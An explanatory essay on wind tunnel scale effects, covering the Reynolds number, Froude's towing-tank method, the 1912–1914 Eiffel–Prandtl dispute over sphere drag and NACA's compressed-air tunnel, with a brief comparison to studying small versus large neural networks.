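# Wind tunnel scale effects and the trustworthiness of small-model experiments

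## Similarity between small and large: the basic ideas

A scale model is a small physical copy of an aircraft, ship or other body, which engineers test in place of the full-size one. Aircraft designers usually test their models in a wind tunnel, a duct in which a fan drives air past a fixed object while a balance measures the forces on it. Models are attractive largely because they cost less. Raju Kulkarni, La Rocca and colleagues (2022), in *Sub-scale flight test model design*, put the cost of a small copy at typically less than 0.01% of an aircraft's market price, and that of a full-size prototype at three to eight times the market price.

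A one-tenth scale model of an aircraft has the same shape as the original, but air can flow differently around a small body than around a large one of the same shape. The drag that a designer measures on the model in a wind tunnel may therefore be a poor guide to the aircraft's drag in flight.

Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same kind of question. They often study small neural networks because large ones are expensive and hard to analyze, and then have to decide how much of what they found holds for the large ones. Aeronautical engineers have worked on their version of the problem for more than a century and have a theory of it, based on fluid physics. It starts with the forces on a body in a moving fluid.

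### Lift, drag and the air next to the surface

Lift is the part of the air's force that acts at right angles to the stream, and drag is the part that acts along it. Both grow with the density and speed of the air and with the size of the body, so the raw force on a small copy is of little use. Engineers divide these influences out. They take the dynamic pressure, which is half the density times the speed squared, multiply it by a reference area such as the area of the wing, and divide the drag by the result:

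C_D = D / (½ρV²S)

Here D is the drag, ρ the density, V the speed and S the wing area. C_D is the drag coefficient, which has no units. The lift coefficient is defined the same way. If the model and the aircraft had the same drag coefficient, one tunnel test would be enough to predict the drag in flight. The designer would multiply the measured coefficient by the aircraft's own dynamic pressure and wing area.

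A model and its full-size counterpart often have different coefficients, and at ordinary speeds the main reason is viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. When one layer of fluid slides over another, each drags on the other. *Comparing fluid mechanics models with experimental data* (Spedding, 2003) states that in air and water, the friction per unit of area equals the viscosity, μ, times the rate at which speed changes from one layer to the next. Air has a very low viscosity compared with a fluid like honey, and for a long time it was reasonable to doubt that it mattered to an aeroplane.

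In a 1904 talk at a mathematics congress in Heidelberg, Ludwig Prandtl explained why friction matters even when a fluid's viscosity is tiny. He proposed that the fluid touching a surface sticks to it (John D. Anderson Jr, Physics Today, 2005). The speed therefore climbs from zero at the surface to the full speed of the stream within a very thin layer, called the boundary layer. Inside this layer the speed changes so steeply that even a tiny viscosity produces a large force. Outside it, friction hardly matters. On slender aerodynamic shapes, friction in the boundary layer accounts for most of the drag.

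A boundary layer can be laminar or turbulent. In a laminar layer, the air moves in smooth sheets that barely mix, while in a turbulent one, eddies carry fast air towards the surface and slow air away from it. The layer usually starts laminar at the front of a body and becomes turbulent further back, a change called transition. According to *Boundary Layer Flows*, a chapter of an Embry-Riddle university textbook, where this happens depends on the surface's roughness and temperature, how the pressure varies along it, unsteadiness in the oncoming air, noise, and the quantity derived in the next part.

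The kind of layer matters towards the back of the body, where the pressure rises in the direction of flow. Air near the surface has already lost much of its energy to friction, and at some point it can no longer advance against the rising pressure. The flow then leaves the surface, which is called separation. The separated flow forms a wake of slow, disordered air, where the pressure is too low to balance the pressure on the front. When the separated region is large, the resulting pressure drag is usually much greater than the friction drag. A turbulent layer causes more friction than a laminar one, but it has faster air near the surface and can follow the body further round before it separates. A change between laminar and turbulent flow in a layer a few millimetres thick can therefore alter the drag of the whole body, sometimes abruptly, as it does with spheres.

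### Deriving the Reynolds number

Nobody can calculate all this from first principles for a complete aircraft with full accuracy. But we can learn a surprising amount from dimensional analysis, a simpler argument that doesn't require solving any equation of motion. Suppose that the drag on a body of a given shape depends only on the body's length and the density, speed and viscosity of the air. Including the drag itself, that makes five quantities, all with units built from mass (M), length (L) and time (T).

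| Quantity | Symbol | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | D | M L / T² |
| Density | ρ | M / L³ |
| Speed | V | L / T |
| Length of the body | L | L |
| Viscosity | μ | M / (L T) |

A law of nature cannot depend on whether people measure in feet or in metres, so we can choose whichever units are convenient. We take the length of the body as the unit of length, and choose the units of time and mass so that the speed of the stream and the density both equal 1. Three of the five quantities then equal 1 for every body in every stream. Only the viscosity, which becomes μ/(ρVL) in these units, and the drag, which becomes D/(ρV²L²), can still differ from case to case.

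The product ρᵃVᵇLᶜ of density, speed and length has the units of force for only one set of powers. Matching the units of mass gives a = 1, matching time gives b = 2, and matching length gives −3a + b + c = 1, so c = 2 and the product is ρV²L². The same method shows that ρVL has the units of viscosity.

If the drag depends on nothing outside the list, then the drag number can depend only on the viscosity number. It is customary to turn the viscosity number upside down:

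Re = ρVL/μ

This is the Reynolds number. The drag number is the drag coefficient apart from a constant factor, since S/L² is the same for all bodies of one shape. The whole result is therefore

C_D = f(Re)

where f is some function that the argument leaves unknown. An experimenter has to measure it. But an experimenter who would otherwise have had to vary density, speed, size and viscosity one after another now has a single curve to trace for each shape and each angle to the stream.

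The Reynolds number is the ratio of a fluid's inertia, or its tendency to keep moving, to the friction that slows it. Raju Kulkarni and colleagues give a typical range of 5 to 30 million for aircraft, so inertia dominates almost everywhere outside the boundary layer.

Osborne Reynolds arrived at the ratio by studying water in pipes. Engineers knew that water sometimes flows through a pipe in straight lines and sometimes in eddies, and that the resistance follows a different law in each case. Straight flow was more likely in narrow pipes and at low speeds. But as Reynolds pointed out in *An Experimental Investigation of the Circumstances* (1883), there is no absolute size or speed in mechanics, so the apparent dependence on the pipe's size must be a dependence on its size relative to something else. He found the basis for this comparison in the equations of motion, whose terms fall into two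 types. The ratio above is the ratio between those types.

He then tested it by drawing water out of a tank through three glass tubes, the widest about an inch across, and letting a thread of dye in with the water. At low speed the dye ran down the tube in a straight line. He raised the speed gradually until, at a critical speed, the thread suddenly broke up and filled the rest of the tube with colour. He could see by the light of an electric spark that the colour consisted of curls. The critical speed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the diameter of the tube. It also fell as he warmed the water from 5 to 22 °C, in step with the fall in viscosity. Both results are to be expected if the flow breaks up at a fixed value of the ratio. In his referee's report for the Royal Society, Stokes recommended publication because Reynolds had shown "for the first time" that the distinction between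 regular and eddying motion depended on a relation of this kind.

The general form of the argument is named after Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, who published it in 1914. If a relation holds among n quantities built from k independent units, it reduces to a relation among n − k pure numbers, which here is 5 − 3 = 2. Others had proved it earlier; a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare lists independent versions by Vaschy in 1892 and Riabouchinsky in 1911. According to the philosopher Sterrett in *Physically Similar Systems*, Buckingham's own contribution was to state clearly what it means for two systems to be similar.

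### Dynamic similarity and its conditions

Two flows are dynamically similar when the bodies have the same shape and the forces at every pair of corresponding points are in the same ratio. The flows then have the same pattern and the same force coefficients. For bodies of the same shape, under the assumptions made so far, equal Reynolds numbers guarantee dynamic similarity, even if the fluids are different. In wind tunnel testing, a scale effect is a difference between the model's results and the full-size aircraft's caused by their different Reynolds numbers.

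The evidence for the principle is very good where its conditions hold. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) compares two measurements of friction in pipes. A Princeton team used compressed air in a pipe 34 metres long, with an apparatus that weighed about 25 tons. A University of Oregon team used a tube 28 centimetres long that weighed about an ounce, and ran several gases and liquid helium through it. Where the Reynolds numbers overlap, the friction factors agree to within about 2%.

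The conditions for similarity matter because much of the later trouble in wind tunnels came from experimenters unknowingly breaking one of them. The first is that the model and the aircraft must have the same shape, including the roughness of their surfaces. Thomas Stanton and J. R. Pannell, who measured fluid friction at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, noted in 1914 that similarity must extend to small surface irregularities, a point they took from the physicist Lord Rayleigh. A one-tenth scale model with the same paint as the aircraft is ten times as rough relative to its size.

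The argument also treats air as incompressible. This is nearly true at low speeds, where air moves out of the way of a body without much change in density. Bolster and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb, that compression is negligible below about half the speed of sound.

The oncoming stream must also be the same in both cases. The derivation described the stream only by its speed. Reynolds had already seen that this was too simple, because his critical speed was very sensitive to any disturbance in the water before it entered the tube. He got consistent results only by keeping the tank as still and as even in temperature as he could. The air in a wind tunnel is disturbed too, because it has just come through a fan.

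All three conditions are cases of one assumption, that the initial list of quantities was complete. Dimensional analysis cannot check this. If another quantity matters, such as the height of the roughness or the speed of sound, it adds another pure number, and the drag coefficient becomes a function of two or three numbers. In a letter to Rayleigh that Sterrett quotes, Buckingham explained that physical knowledge enters once, when someone chooses the variables, and that everything after this step is "mere logic and therefore certain". The choice of variables is a judgement about the world that experiment can overturn.

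### The thousand-mile-an-hour tunnel

Suppose a designer wants to test a one-tenth scale model at the same Reynolds number, ρVL/μ, as an aircraft that flies at 100 miles an hour. The tunnel uses ordinary air, so density and viscosity are the same as in flight. With length reduced to a tenth, the air speed must be ten times higher, or 1,000 miles an hour.

The Mach number is speed divided by the speed of sound, which is about 760 miles an hour near the ground. The designer has now replaced a flight at Mach 0.13 with a test at about Mach 1.3. At that speed the air compresses and shock waves form, across which the pressure jumps. None of this happens to the real aircraft. The test matches the flight's Reynolds number but not its Mach number. The Reynolds number depends on speed times length, while the Mach number depends on speed alone, so in ordinary air only a full-size model can match both.

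Testing a one-tenth-scale model at ten times the speed also has practical problems. If the coefficients stayed the same, the model would have as much drag as the whole aircraft, because the hundredfold rise in dynamic pressure would cancel the hundredfold fall in area. The power needed to drive the air is a worse problem. Margoulis (1921), in *A New Method of Testing Models in Wind Tunnels*, estimated that a tunnel's power grows with the speed to the power 2.75, so ten times the speed requires more than 500 times the power. Margoulis worked in the Paris office of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research body, when laboratories had fans of 100 to 300 horsepower. He calculated that an ordinary tunnel three metres across would need more than 800,000 horsepower to reach the Reynolds number of the largest aeroplanes then flying. He used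 the figure to show that this was impossible, since the air would be moving faster than sound and compression would ruin the results anyway.

If the designer runs the tunnel at 100 miles an hour, the Reynolds number is ten times too low, and the boundary layer changes from laminar to turbulent too far back on the model's wing. On a smooth flat plate, this transition occurs at a Reynolds number of roughly 500,000, counted from the front edge, which in air at this speed is about 16 centimetres back. If we treat the aircraft's wing, two metres from front to back, as such a plate, the boundary layer is laminar over the first twelfth of it and turbulent over the rest. The model's wing is only 20 centimetres from front to back, so the boundary layer is laminar over four-fifths of it. Real wings are curved, which shifts these figures, but the boundary layer on the model is still clearly in a different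 state from the one on the aircraft. It causes too little friction for its size, which makes the drag coefficient too low, but it may also separate too early, which makes the coefficient too high. Which error is larger depends on the shape.

In 1921, laboratories tested models at about one-tenth scale and at speeds appreciably lower than those of aircraft, so their Reynolds numbers were 15 to 35 times too low. Margoulis reported that, relative to the full-size machine, the model's struts had five times the resistance and its streamlined wires had twice the resistance, while its wings produced 30% less lift. He concluded that designers could make no practical use of the results. That was a strong conclusion, and he had a rival tunnel design to promote, but errors this large would indeed hide most of the differences a designer wants to measure.

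Changing the fluid can raise a model's Reynolds number, but the effect is easy to overrate. Bolster and colleagues consider a submarine 110 metres long moving at about 10 metres a second, with a Reynolds number of 1.13 billion. A six-metre copy towed through water at half that speed reaches about 30 million. In a very large wind tunnel at half the speed of sound, the same copy reaches about 70 million, still some 16 times too low. The one other quantity in the formula that engineers can raise greatly without increasing the speed is density, which NACA later raised by compressing the air.

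### Froude's ships

Naval architects had met the same conflict half a century earlier and found a way to manage it. A ship spends part of its power on friction with the water and part on making waves. Waves involve gravity, which was not on the list for aircraft, and gravity adds another pure number, the Froude number, V/√(gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It is named after William Froude, an English engineer who persuaded the Admiralty to pay for a towing tank in the 1870s. Many people thought he was wasting his time. The shipbuilder John Scott Russell had tested many small hulls and concluded that they were no help in predicting how large ships behave.

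One of Froude's hulls was a one-sixteenth scale copy of HMS *Greyhound*. For the waves to match, the copy must have the same Froude number as the ship, so it has to move at a quarter of the ship's speed (the square root of one-sixteenth). At a quarter of the speed and a sixteenth of the length, its Reynolds number is only 1/64 of the ship's. To match the Reynolds number in the same water, the copy would have to move sixteen times as fast as the ship, which would make its Froude number 64 times too high. Only a full-size copy could match both numbers in the same water. Engineers call a match in some of the relevant numbers but not all of them incomplete similarity.

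Froude matched the waves and dealt with friction separately. He towed thin planks that made hardly any waves and worked out from them how friction grows with length and speed. He then subtracted the model's estimated friction from its measured resistance, scaled up the remainder by the rule for waves, and added the estimated friction of the full-size ship. The Admiralty later ran trials with the real *Greyhound*, and the measurements supported his method. The Admiralty's designers and the US Navy both adopted it.

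The procedure works because the two kinds of resistance are nearly independent, so an error in one has little effect on the other. Froude had to know or assume this before he could trust the sum, because it does not follow from the definition of the Froude number. Buckingham made a related point in 1914, that two systems are similar only with respect to a particular phenomenon, and a pair that match in one experiment may behave quite differently in another. Raju Kulkarni and colleagues reach much the same view from modern practice with flying scale models, arguing that no single model can predict everything about how an aircraft will fly and that designers need a set of them, each built to get one kind of behaviour right.

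### Small networks and large ones

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous one, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, and combines the results. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right ones.

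A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Most use a design called the transformer, whose layers contain attention heads. These heads bring information from earlier in the text to the point where the network is predicting. A network's size is its number of weights, which ranges from a few thousand or fewer in a toy network to hundreds of billions or more in a large language model.

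Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's weights do, which training does not reveal, by studying the weights and the network's internal activity. Its two basic terms are "feature" and "circuit". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its internal activity. A circuit is the set of parts that together carry out one identifiable computation.

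Much of this work uses small networks. They take little compute to train, so a researcher can train dozens and change one thing at a time. The researcher also has access to every weight, whereas companies keep the weights of many leading models private. If the network is small enough, one person can sometimes work out everything it does. Researchers can often forecast the training loss of a large network from small ones, using fitted formulas called scaling laws. But the large network may work differently inside, doing the same task by another method or combining methods that a small one has no room for. Even a complete account of the small network would then be wrong about the large one.

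## The dispute over Eiffel's spheres, 1912 to 1914

In 1912 the laboratories of Gustave Eiffel in Paris and Ludwig Prandtl in Göttingen disagreed by a factor of two about the drag of a smooth sphere. The gap needed an explanation, because a sphere is about the simplest shape to test in a wind tunnel and both laboratories were among the best in Europe. Researchers looking for it established the drag crisis, a sharp fall in the drag coefficient of a sphere or cylinder near a critical Reynolds number.

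### Eiffel's falling bodies and wind tunnels

Eiffel left business in 1893, after the Panama Canal company scandal, and turned to research on wind and air resistance. Two French researchers, Cailletet and Colardeau, had already used his tower as a laboratory in 1892. They dropped objects from its second platform, about 116 metres up, each trailing a light thread whose unwinding gave the speed. Once a falling body stops accelerating, air resistance equals its weight. Marchis points out in *Experimental Researches on the Resistance of Air*, a wartime report for NACA, that an experimenter can then add ballast and repeat the drop at a higher speed without changing the shape.

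Eiffel resumed these experiments in 1903 with an apparatus that measured the resistance all the way down. A heavy carriage slid down a vertical cable, carrying the test plate or sphere on springs. A stylus recorded the compression of the springs on a drum that turned in proportion to the speed of the fall, while a tuning fork marked the time. The cable thickened near the ground to brake the carriage. Marchis reports that in one drop the air resisted the plate with a force of 4.90 kg after 60 metres and 7.30 kg after 95 metres. At 60 metres the springs registered all but 0.75 kg of the resistance, and the plate's weight and acceleration accounted for the rest. The speeds reached 40 metres a second. Eiffel could work only when the wind was below two or three metres a second.

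A wind tunnel let Eiffel run tests in any weather. He opened his first in 1909 on the Champ de Mars, at the foot of the tower, whose generators powered it. A fan drew a stream of air across a sealed room with no duct around the stream, so experimenters could stand beside it with their instruments. The stream was 1.5 metres wide and reached 18 metres a second. According to Invention & Technology's *Eiffel Drop Test Machine and Wind Tunnel*, Eiffel had dropped about 40 shapes from the tower, and when he retested many of them in the tunnel he got the same drag.

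This agreement mattered because every wind tunnel relies on the principle of relative motion, that a body experiences the same force whether air moves past it or it moves through still air. In France, the Duc de Guiche, who carried his test surfaces through the air on a car, maintained that tunnels did not fully meet the principle's conditions. He had a point, since the principle requires the tunnel's air to be as free of disturbance as still air, which is hard to achieve with a fan.

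Eiffel ran more than 5,000 tests on the Champ de Mars before noise and the redevelopment of the area forced him out in 1911. His new tunnel, which opened at Auteuil in 1912, had a stream two metres wide and reached 30 metres a second using no more power than the old tunnel's 50 horsepower. The improvement came from a diffuser, a gradually widening passage between the test room and the fan. Air slows down and regains pressure in the diffuser, so the fan needs less power. At top speed the stream carried about 51 kilowatts of kinetic energy, although the motor could supply only 37 kilowatts, because the diffuser recovered much of the stream's energy.

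### Göttingen's objection and Eiffel's reply

Prandtl's tunnel dated from 1908 and stood in a small hut on the edge of Göttingen. A 30-horsepower fan drove the air round a closed circuit at about 10 metres a second. The laboratory was looking for low-drag shapes for airships, and its staff already knew a good deal about separation. Eckert (2017) recounts in *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* that Georg Fuhrmann had compared the pressures on six airship models with calculations for a frictionless fluid. The pressures agreed closely at the front but differed at the stern, which Fuhrmann attributed to the flow leaving the surface there.

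In 1912 Otto Föppl, a Göttingen researcher, published a comparison of sphere measurements. Göttingen's drag coefficients were about twice as large as Eiffel's, and Föppl thought the Paris laboratory had made an obvious error. He and his colleagues suspected that Eiffel had left out a factor of two when processing the data.

The guess was sensible. The dynamic pressure contains a factor of one half, and laboratories differed on whether to include it in their coefficients, so a discrepancy of almost exactly two between respectable laboratories looks much more like a slip over that factor than like new physics. More than a decade later, Bacon and Reid (1924), in *The Resistance of Spheres in Wind Tunnels and in Air*, still had to warn readers that NACA's new coefficients were twice as large as its old ones.

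Eiffel responded with a new series of tests. A plate from his 1914 book, *Essais d'une sphère suspendue à des fils, soufflerie Eiffel*, shows one of his methods. He hung the sphere on wires like a pendulum and used a telescopic sight to measure how far the wind pushed it back. The weight of the sphere and the angle of the wires give the drag. In his 1912 reply to the French Academy of Sciences, he reported that the Paris and Göttingen results agreed at low speeds. Above a critical speed, the drag coefficient fell to little more than half its earlier value. The Göttingen tests had not shown this drop because their air speed was too low.

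For a sphere 16.2 centimetres in diameter, the critical speed was about 12 metres a second. Taking a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of 0.000018 in metric units, we get

Re = ρVL/μ = 1.2 × 12 × 0.162 / 0.000018 ≈ 130,000

The drag coefficient of a smooth sphere usually drops at a Reynolds number of around 300,000, which is roughly where Göttingen later found the drop. The difference between this figure and Eiffel's has to do with how turbulent the air was in each tunnel, a problem that would affect wind tunnel tests for years.

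Eiffel also found that the critical speed was lower for larger spheres, as it should be if the Reynolds number is the deciding factor. His explanation in terms of speed was therefore right for these spheres but not quite general. At Göttingen's speed of 10 metres a second, the same 16.2-centimetre sphere has a Reynolds number of about 108,000, somewhat below Eiffel's critical value. A larger sphere would have raised the Reynolds number, but reaching 300,000 at that speed would have required a sphere 45 centimetres across, and a large body in a narrow stream introduces other errors.

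Toussaint's *Lecture on Aerodynamics* (1923) gives values of 0.03 before the drop and 0.012 after it, in an older French unit. Dividing by half the density of air in the same units turns these into drag coefficients of about 0.48 and 0.19. The change is large enough that drag falls as speed rises, the reverse of the usual effect. If the whole drop occurred at 12 metres a second, the sphere would have to reach about 19 metres a second for its drag to return to its value just before the drop.

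### How a turbulent layer reduces drag

Prandtl based his explanation on his theory of the boundary layer. Air that meets the front of a sphere speeds up as it moves towards the equator, the widest circle across the stream. Its pressure falls, which helps to push the boundary layer downstream. Behind the equator, the air outside the layer slows down and the pressure rises. In a fluid with no friction, the flow would close up completely behind the sphere, and the pressure on the back would balance the pressure on the front, so there would be no drag.

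In a real fluid, a laminar boundary layer can flow only a very short distance against this rising pressure. It separates about 90 degrees from the foremost point of the sphere. The wake is then about as wide as the sphere, and low pressure acts on the sphere's whole rear half.

A turbulent layer has faster air near the surface, so it can follow the sphere round to about 130 degrees. The circle where the flow leaves the surface is then 77% as wide as the sphere and encloses 59% of its frontal area. The drag coefficient falls further, to about 40% of its earlier value, because the pressure in the wake also rises. Air that stays attached beyond the equator slows down and regains some pressure. The turbulent layer's extra friction adds little drag, because friction is a small part of a sphere's drag.

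These angles are approximate. Toussaint put the later separation at about 25 degrees behind the equator, or 115 degrees from the front, whereas modern photographs show it closer to 130. He also described an intermediate range in which the flow was less stable and left the sphere at varying distances behind the equator. But the estimates agree on the direction of the change, and the wake Eiffel observed shrank when the drag dropped.

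Eckert writes that the explanation "at first appeared paradoxical", because engineers thought of turbulence as a source of resistance, which it is in a pipe. Until then, the Göttingen group's boundary layer theory had dealt only with laminar flow, and Prandtl had to extend it to turbulent layers to explain the sphere results.

### The faster tunnel and the trip wire

The Göttingen researchers first had to observe the drop in the drag coefficient themselves. Prandtl visited Auteuil in October 1913 with his former student Theodore von Kármán, and Eiffel afterwards sent him the plans of his fan. Changes to the Göttingen tunnel raised its speed from 10 to 23 metres a second, at which a sphere only 20 centimetres across reaches a Reynolds number of 300,000. The coefficient dropped in Göttingen too, so an error in Eiffel's arithmetic could no longer explain his result. Eckert credits this confirmation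 to a nozzle, which narrows the stream and speeds it up.

This confirmed the drop but not Prandtl's explanation of it. Raising a tunnel's speed can change more than the boundary layer. For example, it might alter the flow far from the surface, or increase interference from the edges of the stream and the sphere's support. To test his explanation, Prandtl needed to change only the boundary layer.

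In 1914 Prandtl fastened a thin wire in a ring round the upstream side of a sphere. The wire made the boundary layer turbulent at a speed at which it would otherwise have stayed laminar, and the drag fell. Smoke in the stream showed that the wake had narrowed, as the theory predicted. The dimples on a golf ball reduce drag in the same way.

The wire lowered the coefficient without a rise in speed, which ruled out any explanation that requires a higher speed for the coefficient to fall. The experiment also showed that roughness does not always add drag. The wire could not have worked just by making the air separate from the surface, because it sat on the front part of the sphere, where separation would have widened the wake.

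Prandtl had shown directly that a turbulent boundary layer is enough to produce the low drag. The evidence that the layer on Eiffel's smooth spheres had become turbulent without a wire was indirect but strong. Both with and without the wire, a large fall in drag accompanied a shrinking wake, and Reynolds's pipe experiments had already made it plausible that a flow would become turbulent by itself at a high enough Reynolds number.

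Bacon and Reid report that in the Göttingen tests with the wire in place, the drag curve had a hysteresis loop near the critical range. The drag at a given speed depended on whether the experimenter had reached that speed from below or above. The same sphere in the same tunnel could therefore have two drag coefficients at a single Reynolds number.

### Why extrapolation would have failed

Both laboratories had measured correctly, at Reynolds numbers on either side of the crisis. Föppl had assumed that when two competent laboratories get different coefficients for the same shape, one of them must have made a mistake. The drop in the coefficient that Eiffel found was real, but his individual figures deserve less confidence. Bacon and Reid note that his curves for different spheres lie further apart than they would if only the Reynolds number mattered, and that his lowest coefficient was below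 nearly everyone else's.

Dimensional analysis gives each shape a single curve of drag coefficient against Reynolds number, but it does not imply that the curve is smooth. For a sphere, the coefficient stays between roughly 0.4 and 0.5 from a Reynolds number of about a thousand up to the crisis, where it drops sharply. Anyone with data from that range would have extended a nearly level line and overestimated the coefficient just beyond the drop by a factor of about two and a half. More measurements in the slow tunnel would have reduced the random error without correcting this mistake, and would have made the level line look even safer.

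This mattered greatly in practice because aircraft of the time had many struts and other round parts, and cylinders go through the same crisis. Eiffel's results for cylinders, as Toussaint reports them, correspond to a drag coefficient of about 1.0 when speed times diameter is 1 square metre per second, and about 0.3 when it is 3.5 or more. If an aircraft with a round strut 10 centimetres thick flies at 35 metres a second, the product is 3.5. For a one-tenth scale model in Eiffel's tunnel at its full speed of 30 metres a second, the product is only 0.3. A designer relying on the model would think the strut had about three times as much drag, relative to its size, as it really has. Streamlined struts had even less drag in Eiffel's tests, about a twelfth that of a round strut below the crisis, so the designer would also overestimate how much drag a streamlined strut would save.

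Prandtl showed with his wire that the slow tunnel could still produce the low-drag flow. Someone who suspected that the state of the boundary layer mattered could have disturbed it on purpose, at low speed, and watched the drag fall. This would have shown that a second kind of flow existed and that the level line might not continue, though not the Reynolds number at which a smooth sphere makes the change by itself. But an experimenter needed an idea about the mechanism to think of the test, and the drag measurements alone did not provide one. Researchers who forecast the test scores of large neural networks from small ones similarly worry about abrupt changes.

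### Rival claims and open questions

Some accounts credit Nikolay Zhukovsky, a Russian pioneer of aerodynamics, with noticing the drop before Eiffel. He is supposed to have guessed that the streamlines leave the sphere at different points at different speeds. That guess is correct, but it does not explain why the point of separation moves, as Prandtl's theory does. These accounts usually cite a 1938 edition of Zhukovsky's collected works, published seventeen years after his death. Such a late edition does not establish when he made the observation, so his priority is possible but poorly supported.

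The case for the French physicist Charles Maurain as an independent discoverer is weaker. It rests on a remark by Toussaint, who directed the aerodynamic institute at Saint-Cyr, that the drop in Eiffel's and Maurain's experiments occurred when speed times radius was about 1.1 square metres per second. This corresponds to a Reynolds number of about 150,000, close to the value for Eiffel's 16.2-centimetre sphere. But Toussaint did not say that Maurain found the effect first or independently. Bacon and Reid date Maurain's paper to 1913, a year after Eiffel's reply, and describe tests over a small range under conditions much like Eiffel's. On this evidence, Maurain was early to confirm the discovery.

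Bacon and Reid also list an Italian experimenter, Costanzi, who published tests of spheres towed through a water basin in October 1912. They gave these tests little weight. Costanzi had used an unusual support, and the results for spheres of different sizes did not fall on one curve.

Prandtl's explanation of the crisis has held up, but it explains only the average behaviour. Near the critical Reynolds number, the flow can switch back and forth between the high-drag and low-drag states. Sideways forces can also appear, even though a sphere is symmetrical. In 2020, physicists still had no full account of this switching or of the unstable, organised eddies involved in it. Computer simulations at such high Reynolds numbers were still rare. Laboratory work is difficult because, as Prandtl's wire had shown, slight roughness or a small disturbance in the stream can set off the change early.

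## NACA's variable-density tunnel and the Sperry Messenger tests

The sphere dispute had taught engineers that a careful experimenter could accurately measure the wrong flow. Munk (1921) reported in *On a New Type of Wind Tunnel* that some critics around 1920 went further and considered tunnel results useless for design. He partly agreed with them. He wrote that model tests had led to streamlined bodies and better wing sections, but had given wrong answers to some questions that mattered greatly to designers. Nobody could be quite sure beforehand which results would apply to the full-size machine.

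Max Munk had studied under Prandtl in Göttingen and joined NACA in Washington in 1920. The committee's laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia, then had a single wind tunnel. According to NASA's biography *Max M. Munk*, it followed a nearly obsolete European design and served mostly to train the staff. More than 20 tunnels were in operation by 1921, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and all of them, including the better ones elsewhere, ran at atmospheric pressure. Margoulis had put the Reynolds numbers in such laboratories at 1/15 to 1/35 of those in flight.

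Munk also thought tunnels were running out of useful work. The theory of frictionless flow was almost complete, and experimenters had already tested it. The answers designers urgently wanted depended on friction, which an ordinary tunnel exaggerated.

### How far out were the models?

Comparisons with flight were rare, because forces are much harder to measure on an aircraft in the air than on a model attached to a balance. *Some Aspects of the Comparison of Model and Full-Scale Tests*, a 1925 lecture by NACA's secretary, D. W. Taylor, describes one of the better comparisons, which concerned propellers. Between May and August 1924, E. P. Lesley tested five propellers in flight on a VE-7 aircraft at Langley. He later tested 0.37-scale copies with a model of the part of the aircraft in the propeller's stream.

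Nobody could measure thrust directly in flight, so the experimenters first found the aircraft's drag by gliding at steady angles with the propeller throttled to almost zero thrust. They calculated the drag from the aircraft's weight and the glide angle. They took the engine's power from calibration runs on a test stand.

The thrust and power coefficients were about 8% higher in flight than on the models, though for one propeller the difference was very small. The efficiencies, which depend on the ratio of thrust to power, nearly agreed. Taylor did not claim to know the cause, which might have been a scale effect or the angle of up to ten degrees between the propeller shaft and the flight path. He also pointed out that a large blade under full load bends more than a small one tested at lower speed, and that moderate bending would account for the whole discrepancy. If so, the results differed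 because the model and the full-size propeller no longer had the same shape, and a higher Reynolds number would not have helped.

Taylor thought the error hardly mattered to a designer. The right diameter for a propeller varies as the sixth root of the coefficient, so an 8% error changes the diameter by only about 1%. He took the same practical view of Froude's ship models, whose use was ultimately justified because their predictions roughly came true. The critics and defenders of tunnels could therefore both be right, depending on what a designer needed to know. But Taylor's defence works only if someone has already compared the model results with those of the full-size aircraft, and for most new aircraft nobody had.

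### Compressing the air

Munk proposed putting the whole tunnel under pressure. Compressing air raises its density but leaves its viscosity almost unchanged, so at 20 atmospheres the same model at the same speed has about 20 times the Reynolds number.

His example was a model wing with a span of 3 feet in a stream of 60 miles an hour, or 88 feet a second. He gave the viscosity of air divided by its density as about 1/700 in units of feet and seconds, so that

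Re = 3 × 88 × 700 ≈ 185,000

The aircraft has ten times the span and flies one and a half times as fast, which makes its Reynolds number 15 times higher, or 2,775,000. Munk seems to have misplaced a decimal point, because the correct viscosity figure is close to 1/7,000, which would make both Reynolds numbers ten times larger. This doesn't change the ratio of 15, which is what matters here. At a pressure of 15 atmospheres, the model would match the aircraft's Reynolds number without any increase in the tunnel's speed.

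Raising the Reynolds number by increasing the air's density puts much less force on the model than raising it by increasing the speed, because the force grows with density times the square of the speed. A twentyfold increase in density multiplies the force by 20, while the same increase in speed would multiply it by 400, even if the air could go that fast without compression effects. Too much force bends the model and requires thick supports, which disturb the flow.

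Munk therefore suggested that a designer first decide how much dynamic pressure the model and its supports could stand, and then choose the air pressure. If the designer raises the air pressure fourfold while keeping the dynamic pressure and the Reynolds number fixed, the speed and the tunnel's diameter can both fall by half. The power, which Munk took to vary as density times the cube of the speed times the square of the diameter, falls to an eighth. The weight of the tunnel's walls also falls by half, because the smaller size more than makes up for the thicker steel. The difficulty of building for high pressures and of making very small models accurately limits how far the designer can go.

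He extended the calculation to an airship 655 feet long flying at 95 miles an hour. A one-hundredth scale model tested at the same speed and 100 atmospheres would have the same Reynolds number. The tunnel would be only two feet across and use about 1,000 horsepower. Since the speed of sound in air hardly depends on pressure, the Mach number would match too, whereas a small model in ordinary air cannot match both.

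Margoulis had a similar scheme that used carbon dioxide. At atmospheric pressure, its viscosity divided by its density is a little over half that of air. He calculated that replacing air with carbon dioxide at this pressure would save about three-quarters of the power needed for a given Reynolds number and tunnel size. Compressing the gas to about 15 atmospheres and cooling it to −20 °C would cut the power by a factor of 1,088. With 300 horsepower, a tunnel two metres across could then reach the Reynolds number of the largest aircraft. By changing the pressure, the experimenter could also choose the speed and the Reynolds number separately, within limits. Margoulis planned to run propeller tests below atmospheric pressure so that the fan could drive the thin gas faster.

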